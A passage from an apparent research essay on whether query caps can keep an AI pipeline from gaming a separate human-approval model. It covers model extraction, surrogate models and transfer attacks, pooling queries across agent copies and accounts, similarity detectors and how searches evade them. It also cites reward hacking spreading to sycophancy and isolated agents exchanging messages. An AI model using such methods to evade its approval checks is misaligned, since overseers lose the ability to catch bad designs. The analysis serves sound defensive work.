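Later work removed some of these limits. In 2020, the obstacle for deep networks was computing time, which grew exponentially with the number of neurons, while the number of queries grew much more slowly. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaced the slow step with one that took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer for a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) extends this work by using all the numbers a network returns instead of one.

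Returning only labels no longer rules out exact recovery either. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reports recovering networks with up to 100,000 parameters from labels, within several hours on a single processor core. According to *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), these networks had at most four neurons, and so few neurons can still have many parameters because each can have a very large number of inputs. That paper introduces a method that uses the shape of the decision boundary and keeps both the number of queries and the computing time manageable as networks grow.

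These methods are still far from able to reconstruct an approval model based on a modern language model. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) points out that the fast attacks have worked on fairly small or simple ReLU networks, typically with 64-bit arithmetic, and do not apply to its own larger networks with 16-bit arithmetic. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, call complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. At 100 queries a day, recovering a billion private parameters would take about 27,000 years, even if each parameter needed only one query.

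Even small networks can be hard to recover completely. Jagielski and colleagues describe a network of width 3k whose output is zero except on a tiny part of the input space. If each input can take 256 values, finding that part can take about 256^k queries, or about 17 million when k is 3. A false approval that depends on a rare combination of details could be just as hard for someone copying the model to find, but it would also be hard for the company to find and correct.

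### More queries to a language model

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that tests how copies improve with the query budget. Its targets are generative models, which return text rather than a decision. The original was a language model with 70 billion parameters, and the copies started from a related model with 8 billion. The benchmark measured the copies' average accuracy on six sets of questions and how closely their responses resembled the original's. A resemblance score of zero means roughly that two responses are no more alike than unrelated texts.

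| Attack | Accuracy after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries | Resemblance after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD, trains on the responses | 60.7%, 61.1%, 60.5% | 0.34, 0.34, 0.14 |
| SODA, also trains on preferences between the original's responses and a copy's | 60.9%, 61.1%, 61.4% | 0.34, 0.34, 0.16 |
| QEDKS, asks follow-up questions | 59.9%, 59.1%, 57.7% | 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 |
| Model Leeching, trains only on the extracted answers | 61.7%, 61.1%, 56.3% | 0.34, 0.07, −0.01 |

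A hundred times as many queries barely helped any of the attacks, and some copies got much worse. For SeqKD and SODA, the larger sets included all the queries from the smaller ones, so the training is a more likely cause than a lack of information. Liu and colleagues used the same training settings at every budget, and after 10,000 queries the SeqKD copy had become so repetitive that 46 percent of its four-word sequences repeated earlier ones in the same response. A searcher who adjusted the settings or stopped training earlier could probably avoid much of the decline.

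The copies started from a capable language model, so most of their accuracy was presumably there before the first query. The benchmark therefore can't show that 100 queries are enough to copy an approval model, because that copy would have to learn the company's particular standards. The number of queries is also a poor measure of how good a copy will be, since accuracy in the benchmark differed little between caps of 100 and 10,000 queries but depended a good deal on the training method.

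### Copying as a failure of isolation

For a company that sells access to a model, a copy mainly means lost revenue. An approval service has another reason to prevent copying, because a copy inside the pipeline is the kind of human model that isolation was meant to keep out.

To cause this harm, a copy only needs to be accurate on ordinary inputs, the easiest of the three goals. A copy that predicts people better than the original does would be useless for finding the original's mistakes, but it would be an even better human model. A query cap could therefore make false approvals hard to find by copying and still fail to stop the screened system from learning to model people.

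Ordinary use could be enough to produce such a copy. At 100 submissions a day, the pipeline collects 5,000 labelled designs in 50 days. Jagielski and colleagues' better copies used 4,000 answers to reach at least 94 percent agreement. An engineer can train a predictor on the log without anyone submitting an unusual query. If the engineer then uses the predictor to choose among designs, its predictions of how the reviewers will respond affect every design that survives.

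A copy may also reveal facts about particular people. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy a face-recognition model trained on pictures of 40 people. From the copy they reconstructed recognisable faces of all 40, which would have taken about 800,000 queries to the original. An approval model trained on the decisions of a few named reviewers might reveal what each of them often misses, though the experiment doesn't show how likely that is.

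Partial copies do some of this harm. In the invented example of the mass transit audit, a design that passed had a 90 percent probability of being good when 10 percent of bad designs also passed. If a partial copy raises that 10 percent to 20, the probability falls to 82 percent, and at 30 percent it falls to 75. The first ten-point increase lowers the probability the most, so even a small amount of copying weakens the audit.

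A searcher can also learn one useful fact without copying the rest of the model. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, study how to measure whether a classifier treats groups of people differently. In their experiments, an auditor could estimate the difference accurately while several classifiers remained consistent with the answers. They see this as an advantage, because the owner can allow an audit without giving the model away. But it also means the pipeline can still learn what sways an approval service's reviewers when it can't reconstruct the approval model.

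Measuring a difference in approval rates takes few queries. For example, about 200 designs that say "telemetry" and 200 that say "upload" are enough to estimate the difference between their approval rates to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. That takes four days at the company's rate limit. Submitting the same designs in both wordings would usually take fewer queries.

The harm from such a fact depends on how the pipeline uses it. Learning that people want a prompt before an upload leads to tools that ask first, which the company would presumably want. Learning that people worry less about "telemetry" improves only the description of a tool, so bad designs become more likely to pass the audit. In Kumar and Garrabrant's terms, the first fact concerns what people want, and the second concerns how they judge whether they are getting it. An approval or rejection reflects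 both, so a pipeline that trains on the answers will learn both.

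## What can a screened system do without spending queries?

Searching with the real approval model uses one query per step, including the steps that only show which way to go next. If the searcher has a surrogate, a substitute model that it can query without limit, it can take those steps there instead. It can try a million versions of a design if it has the computing time, and only the versions it submits to the real model count against the cap.

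The submissions succeed only if the surrogate's errors transfer, meaning that the approval model makes the same errors. Suppose the company's pipeline has found many unacceptable designs that its surrogate approves, and the approval model would also approve one in ten of them. If the attempts are independent, the pipeline needs seven submissions for a better than even chance of a false approval, or 69 if the rate is one in 100. But attempts that rely on the same flaw tend to fail together. If the surrogate approves anything called "telemetry" and the approval model doesn't, submitting a thousand designs that rely on that name is no more likely to succeed than submitting one.

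This is consistent with the list bound, which assumed that each proposal on the searcher's list had a tiny probability p of being a false approval. A good surrogate puts proposals with a much higher p at the top of the list.

### Surrogates trained on the model's answers

In an early demonstration, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries to train a substitute for a classifier hosted by Amazon, then searched the substitute for inputs that would fool the original. These inputs fooled it 96 percent of the time, and the same method worked 89 percent of the time against a classifier hosted by Google.

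The substitute can be a different kind of model from the original. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that neural networks and logistic models could both stand in for every kind of model in the study except decision trees. The substitute can also be an imperfect copy. In one test by Papernot and colleagues, a better training method raised a substitute's agreement with a neural network from 78 percent to 89 percent.

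A searcher also has to build a substitute like this only once, and can then use it for any number of inputs. With a budget of 5,000 queries, building it takes 800 and leaves 4,200 for submissions. At a success rate of 89 percent, about 3,700 of those would be errors. The same budget would cover only about four of the searches that Hu and colleagues ran on a typed decision model. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a cap that looks strict for one search may be generous for a searcher who wants many false approvals.

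Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, build a new surrogate for each picture they attack. Their method works as follows:

1. It draws 10,000 other pictures at random, picks the 299 closest to the target picture, and asks the classifier to label them. With the target itself, this takes 300 queries.
2. It trains a small neural network on the 300 labelled pictures.
3. It follows the slope of this surrogate to an altered picture that the surrogate labels wrongly, which takes no queries.
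4. It submits the altered picture to the classifier. If the classifier gives the same wrong label, the attack has succeeded.
5. Otherwise it adds the failed picture and its label to the training data, confines the next search to a smaller region around that picture, and trains the surrogate again.

The method prepares ten altered pictures per round, so a cap of 500 queries allows about 20 rounds. Chistyakova and Pautov tested it on 100 ImageNet photographs with that cap. When the model returned scores, they compared the method with two others that make random changes and keep those that help.

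| Classifier | Surrogate method | Square Attack | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 100% | 26% | 79% |

A perfect result on 100 photographs is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 percent. The advantage over the older methods on ViT-B is far too large to be chance.

With label-only answers, almost every method reached 100 percent success, so the success rates barely distinguish them. HopSkipJump succeeded on every photograph here, compared with only a fifth at the same cap in the tests by Liu and colleagues, because it could make much larger changes. On ViT-B, its largest change to any colour value was on average 3.4 times that of the surrogate method. Another older method, GeoDA, came within about 15 percent of the surrogate method's figure. The surrogate method's smaller changes would matter little with an approval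 model, which doesn't require a design to resemble an earlier one.

The surrogate method used about 488 queries per picture, but it may have needed fewer to succeed, because after a success it uses the rest of its queries to look for a closer example.

### What the guarantee assumes

Chistyakova and Pautov also prove that, under certain assumptions, their method must succeed within a fixed number of rounds. The method adds each failed attempt to the surrogate's training data with the classifier's label, and the surrogate has to learn that label by a clear margin. The next attempt must fool the surrogate while lying close to the failed one. As the region shrinks, the two get so close that the surrogate can't label them differently unless its output changes extremely steeply. Some attempt must therefore fool the classifier before that point.

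Let δ be the radius of the original search region, t the factor by which it shrinks each round, γ the steepest slope of the surrogate and ε its margin on the training data. The method succeeds once the number of rounds reaches about

ln(γδ/ε) / ln(1/t)

The experiments used δ = 0.125 and t = 0.99. With invented values of γ = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 250 rounds. At ten submissions per round, that is 2,500 queries, five times the experiments' cap. The high success rates are therefore probably due more to good surrogates than to the shrinking region.

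The strongest assumption is that in every round the search finds an input that fools the surrogate, however small the region has become. If the classifier makes no mistakes near the target picture, this assumption must eventually fail, because otherwise the proof would guarantee a mistake that doesn't exist. Chistyakova and Pautov say that users can check the assumption in practice, and they leave weakening it to future work.

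The cycle of training, searching and correcting also applies to software designs, though the proof doesn't, because designs have no slope to follow. For example, an engineer could train a predictor on 300 past verdicts, submit the designs it rates highest, and retrain it whenever a verdict differs from its prediction.

### Surrogates that cost no queries at all

A searcher can also train a surrogate on large published collections of other people's choices between two language model outputs. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, trained reward models on two such collections, with 42,537 and 75,077 pairs. These models ranked only 63 and 69 percent of new pairs correctly, so they would be crude predictors of what a particular group of reviewers will accept. The pairs also compare chatbot answers, not backup programs. But if the company trained its approval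 model partly on the same collections, the surrogate could have the same gaps.

The more important source is a language model pretrained on a great deal of what people write about each other's conduct. Without further training, it can predict that customers will object to a tool that silently uploads their files. Researchers already use such models in place of human judges. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used one to compare outputs, although the model had never seen the study's preference data, and cites evidence that such judgements correlate well with people's. Drexler's approval model would also learn largely from published writing. A pipeline built on a general language model would therefore contain a rough surrogate for the approval model before its first query, which defeats much of the purpose of keeping that model in a separate service.

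Pathmanathan and Huang provide some evidence of what a searcher can do with general knowledge alone. They compared three ways of altering a response so that a reward model would score it incorrectly. Their own method used the reward model's scores while writing each word. The other two worked without the reward model. One made random changes, and the other asked a language model to change attributes likely to matter.

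The methods without access to the scores failed to make good responses score badly, but they did about as well as the method that used the scores at making bad responses score well. A bad response that scores well corresponds to a false approval, so in this experiment access to the scores helped least with the errors that a cap is supposed to hide. However, these reward models already misranked about a third of ordinary pairs, so false approvals must have been easy to find. A more accurate approval model would leave fewer for a searcher to find by chance.

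### Queries spent in training

The screened system may also have trained against the approval model before anyone imposed a cap. Reinforcement learning, in which a system produces outputs and adjusts itself towards those that score well, uses many scores. In the experiments in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), ordinary training on real preference data gave its best results after about 80 steps. With a batch size of 64, that is at least 5,120 scores, more than the budget of 5,000 in the running example. These scores have shaped the system's parameters, even though it keeps no record of them.

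This kind of training teaches a system about one particular model. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against single reward models and found that the trained models were highly tuned to the reward model used. As training went on, other reward models increasingly disagreed with that one about which outputs were good. A searcher could not have learned the reward model's peculiarities from public data.

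Bukharin and colleagues show how much a system can retain from deliberate training of this kind. They trained a language model to write responses that a target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. They then had it write four responses to each of 128 test prompts and kept the one on which the two reward models disagreed most. In every case, the target scored that response above average, while a third, larger reward model, used as a proxy for human judgment, scored it near the very bottom. An attack that replaced words with synonyms never met this standard, even with at least 50 attempts per prompt. Four queries per prompt were enough because the part of the search that needed many queries had already taken place in training.

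What a system learns on one task can also spread to others. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to cheat on programming tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2 to 58.7 percent. Training it only to be sycophantic raised its rate of cheating on programming tasks from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that such behaviour can persist even when developers change the evaluator. Replacing the approval model after training would therefore remove some, but perhaps not all, of the system's advantage.

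In the transcript bound, Q must include every answer that influenced the screened system, no matter when it arrived. A company that wants Q to start at zero must train the system against a different model and use the approval model only for screening.

### How far reward models share their errors

Whether a surrogate outside the query budget is useful depends on how many errors it shares with the approval model. Eisenstein and colleagues studied shared errors in reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They pretrained five language models from scratch, each with different starting parameters and a different sample of training text. They then turned each one into five reward models, for 25 in total, and repeated this for several tasks and model sizes.

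The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when choosing the best of 16 outputs, two models with different pretraining picked different winners more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more and overrated each other's winners. So if the company builds its approval model on a public language model, a searcher who starts from the same language model will get a surrogate that shares more of the approval model's errors.

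A natural defence is to combine several reward models into an ensemble, so that a mistake by one of them has less effect. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five by selecting the summary with the highest average score, then used a larger reward model to check whether it beat an unselected one. The selected summary won 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90 percent with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Separate pretraining is expensive, and *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper ensembles whose members share one base network, which presumably leads them to make more of the same errors.

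Some errors survived in every ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that language models developed during training and that all members of an ensemble rewarded:

- answering in lists
- writing longer summaries
- copying more from the source text
- writing shorter summaries when the goal was factual accuracy
- leaving out numbers, also when the goal was accuracy

Lists made up about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data, so people showed no preference for them. After training against the ensemble of reward models, about half of the answers were lists. A searcher could have found this error by training a surrogate on the same data, but would not have found it by studying the data alone. Eisenstein and colleagues think that when outputs move far from the training data, all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their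 agreement doesn't show that they are right.

Bukharin and colleagues, by contrast, found little transfer when they attacked three leading reward models. The attacks transferred weakly for one model and not at all between the other two, both from Nvidia's Nemotron family. Each model had a different weakness. One gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. Human judges confirmed between 79 and 100 percent of the attacks on each model.

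But their search was designed to find errors of this kind. It gave the second reward model's low score 8 to 12 times the weight of the target's high score, so it avoided responses that both models scored highly. For two of the three targets, the second model was also one of the three, so the search selected responses that would fail to transfer to it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss responses that all the reward models overrate. The experiment therefore shows that large errors peculiar to one model exist, but not what share of all errors they make up.

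An ensemble and a query cap protect against much the same errors, so combining them adds less protection than a company might hope. An ensemble catches mistakes that only one of its members makes, and a cap makes those mistakes hard to find because a searcher can't find them on a surrogate model. Neither defence does much about mistakes that every model of people's preferences makes, which a searcher can find using its own surrogate.

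A screened system can also check whether a design is unusual, which doesn't require models to disagree. Yu and colleagues tested a check of this kind, a penalty for unfamiliar answers. On mixed reasoning problems with 512 candidates, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model gave 22.1 percent correct answers, compared with 11.0 percent for combining familiarity with the reward model's score and 1.7 percent for the reward model alone. Such a check could catch errors that models share but that only appear in unusual designs. It would probably miss a tool that describes its uploads as "telemetry", because ordinary software does the same.

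### When a cap still binds

A cap limits a search for any kind of error if the screened system knows little about people. Suppose the company's pipeline were a numerical optimiser that adjusts the settings of a backup program, such as how long it keeps old files, and had never processed any text. It would have no way to guess that people mind losing their photographs more than their temporary files. It would have to learn their preferences entirely from the approval model's answers, so the earlier estimates for searches without a surrogate would apply. A pipeline that writes whole programs from English descriptions almost certainly has more information about people's preferences than this.

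When a pipeline does contain knowledge about people, a cap mainly prevents it from exploiting errors unique to the approval model, such as giving higher scores to text without punctuation. The pipeline has to spend queries to discover these errors, unless it has already trained against the same model.

The company could estimate how many errors its approval model shares with a searcher's surrogate. It would train its own surrogate on public data, collect unacceptable designs that this surrogate approves, and submit them to the approval model. If one in ten passed, no practical cap would stop a searcher with a similar surrogate. If none of 1,000 independent designs passed, the true rate would probably be below 0.3 percent. At 0.3 percent, a searcher would still have an even chance of a false approval after about 230 submissions, which the pipeline can make in less than three days.

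## Can the budget be evaded by spreading queries over many accounts or copies?

The estimates so far assume one searcher with one budget. But the company's pipeline may run many copies of an AI agent that designs software, and replace them all with a new version next month. A cap of 5,000 queries is therefore ambiguous unless the company specifies whether it applies to each copy, each version, or all of them combined.

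### Whose queries count

The company could apply the cap to each running copy, each model version, each line of descent (a version and all the earlier versions it was developed from) or the whole pipeline. Suppose the pipeline uses two families of design agent, runs ten copies of each, and gets a new version of each every month.

| The cap applies to | Budgets opened in a year | Queries allowed in a year |
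|---|---|---|
| each running copy | 240 | 1.2 million |
| each model version | 24 | 120,000 |
| each line of descent | 2 | 10,000 |
| the whole pipeline | 1 | 5,000 |

The company replaces every version after a month. If the pipeline can submit only 100 designs a day, a version can use at most about 3,000 queries in that time, so a cap of 5,000 on each copy or version never takes effect.

A fresh budget for each version also doesn't count any answers to earlier versions that shaped the new version in training. Counting by line of descent solves this as long as the two families never exchange anything. If engineers copy successful designs from one family to the other, only a cap on the whole pipeline counts all the answers that can influence the next submission.

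### What sharing adds

If k parties have Q queries each and share their answers, they can do anything that one searcher with k × Q queries could do. The transcript bound on their chance of success becomes 2^(kbQ) × p, where b is again the number of bits per answer. If they don't share answers, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is at most k × 2^(bQ) × p.

Suppose ten copies each receive ten label-only answers, and p is one in a million. If the copies don't share their answers, the chance of a false approval is at most about 1 percent. If they do, they have 100 answers between them, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

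Even a limit of one query per copy can be too loose. In the earlier example of a harmful synchroniser with 20 unknown details, 19 copies could each test one detail on a harmless design, and a twentieth could submit the resulting synchroniser. The tests are independent, so the copies can run them all at once, and a rate limit on each copy would not slow them down.

Sharing matters much less if every answer is a rejection. The chance of success is then at most k × Q × p whether or not the copies share, and sharing only keeps them from trying the same proposal twice.

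Copies can share answers without communicating directly. A pipeline normally logs its submissions and the verdicts, and a later copy may read the log or train on it. Attempts to isolate the copies may also fail, in which case they could pool their separate budgets. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration ...* that supposedly isolated AI agents had exchanged messages.

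Selection passes on information even if the copies have no memory and nobody reads the log. Suppose the pipeline makes 100 variants of an agent, submits one design from each, keeps one variant whose design passed, and makes the next 100 variants from it. No variant sees an answer, but each round has 100 possible survivors, so after g rounds the surviving design is one of up to 100^g possibilities. If p is one in a million, the pipeline needs at least three rounds, or 300 queries, for an even chance of a false approval. That is far more than the minimum of 19 for a searcher with a memory, but the pipeline can still make them in three days.

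### Many accounts on a leaderboard

A company can at least count the queries its own pipeline makes. If outsiders can use the service, the company can only count queries per account, and one person may hold several accounts. Competition organisers have the same problem. The Ladder shows an account a new score only when it clearly beats that account's previous best, so it depends on each team using only one account.

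Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, worked out how much protection is lost when a participant uses M accounts. Let n be the number of hidden labels, k the total number of submissions and η the precision of the displayed scores. The proof shows that the chance of any displayed score being wrong by more than η is at most

2 × (2k)^(M/η + 1) × e^(−η²n/2)

The number of accounts, M, appears in the exponent because each account has its own record, so there can be M times as many improvements to track.

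Suppose an organiser wants scores accurate to within 0.1 with 99 percent probability. For 1,000 submissions from one account, the bound requires about 18,000 hidden labels. Increasing the submissions to 10,000 raises this to about 23,000, while increasing the accounts to ten raises it to about 155,000. The number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions but in proportion to the number of accounts.

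If a participant opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder works like an ordinary leaderboard, because it always shows an account's first score. In a simulation with 1,000 hidden labels, a majority vote over random guesses raised the displayed score on an ordinary leaderboard from 0.5 to 0.8 within 1,000 submissions. Someone with 1,000 accounts could do the same on the Ladder.

Zheng also shows that someone with two accounts can work out every hidden label on a leaderboard that displays exact ranks but no scores, because each account's rank reveals whether the other has overtaken it. An approval service that ranked designs by predicted approval could have a similar weakness.

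The formula gives an upper bound, and Zheng found no attack that reaches it, so several accounts may do less damage than it allows. The earlier table of harmless approvals also suggests that extra accounts can weaken an approval service's budget. If an account may receive only one harmless approval before the operator closes it, a searcher needs at least 1,000 queries with one account, but at least 29 with five, for an even chance of a one-in-a-million false approval.

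### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

People already use many accounts to copy language models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. They used the answers for distillation, or training one model on another's outputs.

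These figures are Anthropic's own claims about its competitors. If they are right, the average account made about 670 exchanges, though some may have made far more. A budget of 5,000 queries per account would not have stopped the average account, and a limit of 100 queries a day would have let it finish in about a week.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that doesn't require the provider to identify which accounts belong together. A language model uses random numbers to choose among possible responses. The provider sorts requests into groups by meaning, and derives the random numbers for each response from the group and from how many requests the account has already made in it. Someone with one account gets the usual variety of responses. But if 50 accounts each make their first request in the same group, they get the same random numbers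 and therefore similar responses, so the extra accounts add little.

The guarantee concerns a copier with K accounts and T queries per account. It sets an upper limit on the gap between how well the copy fits the collected responses and how well it fits new ones. Normally this limit is proportional to 1/√(KT). In the simplest case, where the model generates outputs without any request, the defence makes it proportional to 1/√T, as if the copier had only one account. With 50 accounts, the defence makes the limit about seven times as large.

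With T requests, the main term shrinks in proportion to 1/√(NT), where N is the number of groups that the copier's task involves. The defence is therefore guaranteed to have an effect only if N is much smaller than the number of accounts. The proof also assumes that similar requests with the same random numbers produce similar responses.

Diao and colleagues tested the defence on language models by asking a large model ten versions of each question and training smaller models on its responses. Related questions received the same random numbers 70 percent of the time, to allow for mistakes in the grouping.

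| Test and copy | Before training | Trained on ordinary responses | Trained on defended responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| School maths, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Harder maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| Harder maths, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The copies kept between 56 and 81 percent of their gains, so copying was still worthwhile. Diao and colleagues also concede that a copier who worked out the grouping might get around the defence.

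Repeating the same random choices across accounts would not help an approval service that returns a fixed verdict for each design, because such a service makes no random choices. If 50 accounts submit 50 different designs, they get 50 verdicts, and each can reveal something new.

### Comparing the queries themselves

An operator who can't tell which accounts belong together can look for related queries instead, because a search that refines one input has to submit many near-copies of it. A similarity detector stores past queries and flags any new query that is too close to them. The operator then refuses the query or suspends the account.

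*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) presents such a detector for pictures. A neural network turns each picture into 256 numbers, placing similar pictures close together. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 nearest pictures that the same account has submitted and averages their distances. If the average is below a threshold, the operator cancels the account. Chen et al. set the threshold to flag 0.1 percent of ordinary pictures.

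The study measured each attack by the number of accounts it used up. The Boundary Attack took about 14,700 queries and 288 accounts to produce one altered picture. That is about 51 queries per account, just enough to fill the detector's 50 places and trigger it. Against a searcher who makes no effort to hide, the detector therefore works like a budget of 51 similar queries per account.

When Chen and colleagues disguised the queries, the most effective attack still used up 97 accounts on average. They considered this expensive, since opening an account might require a credit card or a phone number. But the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's report would be enough for about 250 such attacks.

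Suspending an account also gives the searcher information about the detector, which Chen and colleagues estimate at about 5.6 bits per account. The operator could reduce this leak to about 4.4 bits by suspending accounts only when their number of queries reaches a power of two. But the delay would give the searcher extra queries, so a direct attack might need only half as many accounts.

Blacklight, a detector by Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compares each query with those of all accounts, so dividing a search among accounts doesn't hide it. It works as follows:

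1. It rounds the picture's colour values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. It takes every run of 20 or 50 neighbouring values and converts each run into a code with a secret one-way function.
3. It keeps 50 of these codes as the picture's fingerprint.
4. It flags the picture if more than 25 codes match those of any stored picture.

Blacklight refuses flagged queries instead of closing accounts. Li and colleagues argue that a determined attacker can always open another account, and that a refused query harms a wrongly flagged user less than a closed account would. In their tests, Blacklight detected most attacks within seven queries, though the Boundary Attack took up to 48 on average. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries when Blacklight refused everything it flagged.

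They also tested the detector by Chen and colleagues against attackers who continued after being detected. The detector flagged less than 2 percent of the attack queries, and between 78 and 100 percent of the attacks succeeded. One reason is that it clears an account's stored queries after each detection, so an attacker who continues from a new account starts with no stored queries.

Blacklight also has to clear its store periodically, for example once a day. A searcher who stops at each refusal and waits for the store to clear can make roughly one useful query a day, so the detector acts as a rate limit. The fastest attack in Li and colleagues' tests needed 1,092 days on average, but newer attacks need far fewer queries. DPAttack's successful searches took a median of 39 queries, or less than six weeks at one query a day. They had the easier goal of producing any wrong label.

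Similarity detectors can also flag attempts to copy a model. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) cites one called SEAT, which can force a searcher to create as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. Needing that many accounts might deter an individual, but hardly a company that has thousands. SEAT would also miss an engineer who trains a predictor on the log of ordinary submissions.

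### Detection and false alarms

A detector catches more searches if it flags queries that are further apart, but it then also flags more honest ones. Hooda and colleagues prove a limit for searchers who add random noise to an input:

detection rate ≤ probability that the noise is smaller than R × D / (1 − f)

Here D is the average distance between two harmless queries and f is the false alarm rate. R measures how much the detector distorts distances, and is 1 if it preserves them perfectly. A threshold much larger than the typical distance between harmless queries would flag many of them, so a low false alarm rate limits how large a change the detector can catch.

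The formula is little help in judging how steep the trade-off is. Raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 1 percent increases the right-hand distance by less than 1 percent. Hooda and colleagues' measurements on two large picture collections are more useful, and they show that higher detection always came with more false alarms. The trade-off got worse as the searcher added more noise, but the noise also made the searcher's estimate of which way to go less accurate.

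In Li and colleagues' tests, flagging queries at 15 matching codes instead of 25 increased false alarms from none to 0.74 percent, or about five a week for a pipeline that submits 100 designs a day. When attackers could make unusually large changes, the lower threshold raised detection of the Boundary Attack from 40 percent to 95 percent but left detection of HopSkipJump at 40 percent.

That estimate is probably much too low for an approval service, because it comes from unrelated pictures. The company's backup programs resemble one another, which makes D small, and honest revision makes it smaller still. For example, when the model rejects a synchroniser that uploads error logs silently, an engineer will add a prompt and submit nearly the same design again. This looks like the start of a search to a similarity detector.

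Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested detectors on harmless queries that resemble one another. They used 100 sequences of each kind, with 50 queries per sequence. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged, first for small pictures and then for ImageNet.

| Detector | Searches | Noisy copies of one picture | Frames from a fixed camera |
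|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, usual settings | 100 / 100 | 97 / 76 | 100 / 96 |
| Blacklight, adjusted to avoid false alarms | 53 / 41 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Lee and colleagues' detector | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Blacklight therefore either flagged nearly all the camera footage or missed about half of the searches. Lee and colleagues avoid this tradeoff with a second check. Once their detector has found at least 15 similar queries, it tests whether the classifier's successive scores are correlated. In a search, each query depends on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift in one direction. Scores for camera frames vary without such a pattern.

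This check would also flag an honest engineer who revises a rejected design, because the revisions respond to earlier answers and push the score upwards, producing both the similarity and the drift. Lee and colleagues did not test sequences of this kind.

Their results were also weaker when they hid searches in a long stream of other pictures. The detector still found every search, but its false-alarm rate on ImageNet averaged 6 percent, which would mean wrongly flagging six designs a day in the company's pipeline. It needed about 45 queries on average to detect a search there, while DPAttack succeeded on about half of the photographs within 50 queries.

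Blacklight and the detector by Chen and colleagues both did well in their developers' own tests, but later attacks designed to evade similarity detectors got past both. Lee and colleagues report that their detector withstood one such attack. Given that history, the result needs confirmation from researchers who are trying to defeat the detector.

An operator could also make similar queries share a budget, without treating anyone as an attacker. For example, a design and all its close variants might share ten queries, no matter which account or copy of an agent submits them. Engineers could still revise a rejected design several times, but a search that needs hundreds of small edits to one design would run out of queries.

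But a searcher could still rewrite a harmful tool from scratch, or test each suspicious detail in a different harmless tool. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their detector, which only protects against attempts to alter a particular picture. Their classifier was right 92 percent of the time, so someone who would accept any mistake could expect to find one after trying about 13 unrelated pictures, which a similarity detector would not flag.

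## How would one choose the budget, and what would it cost?

For a pipeline that doesn't learn from the answers, the calculation is short. Let p be the share of submissions that are false approvals, and let r be the highest chance of any false approval that the company will accept over the whole budget. Each query adds at most p to that chance, so the cap is

Q = r / p

With r at 1 percent and p at 0.01 percent, the company can allow 100 queries, which its pipeline would use up in a day. The budget of 5,000 in the running example would meet the same limit only if p were at most one in 500,000. If the company renews the 100 queries every month, the chance of at least one false approval reaches 11 percent in a year.

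Login systems already have caps of this kind. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), allows at most 100 consecutive failed attempts before the system must disable the login method. NIST chose the number to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of restoring a locked account. Someone guessing a six-digit code has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it in 100 attempts. For fingerprints and faces, the standard requires a false match rate of at most one in 10,000 and allows up to 100 failures if the system also checks for fakes, or 50 if it doesn't. Over 100 attempts, that rate gives at most a 1 percent chance of a false match, the same percentage as in the company's calculation.

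But login systems have two advantages over an approval service. Their designers know p for a six-digit code because they set the number of possible codes. And normally only the account holder succeeds, so NIST recommends resetting the count after a successful login. An approval service can't do this, because a searcher could submit a harmless design to reset the count whenever it got high.

### The audit behind the number

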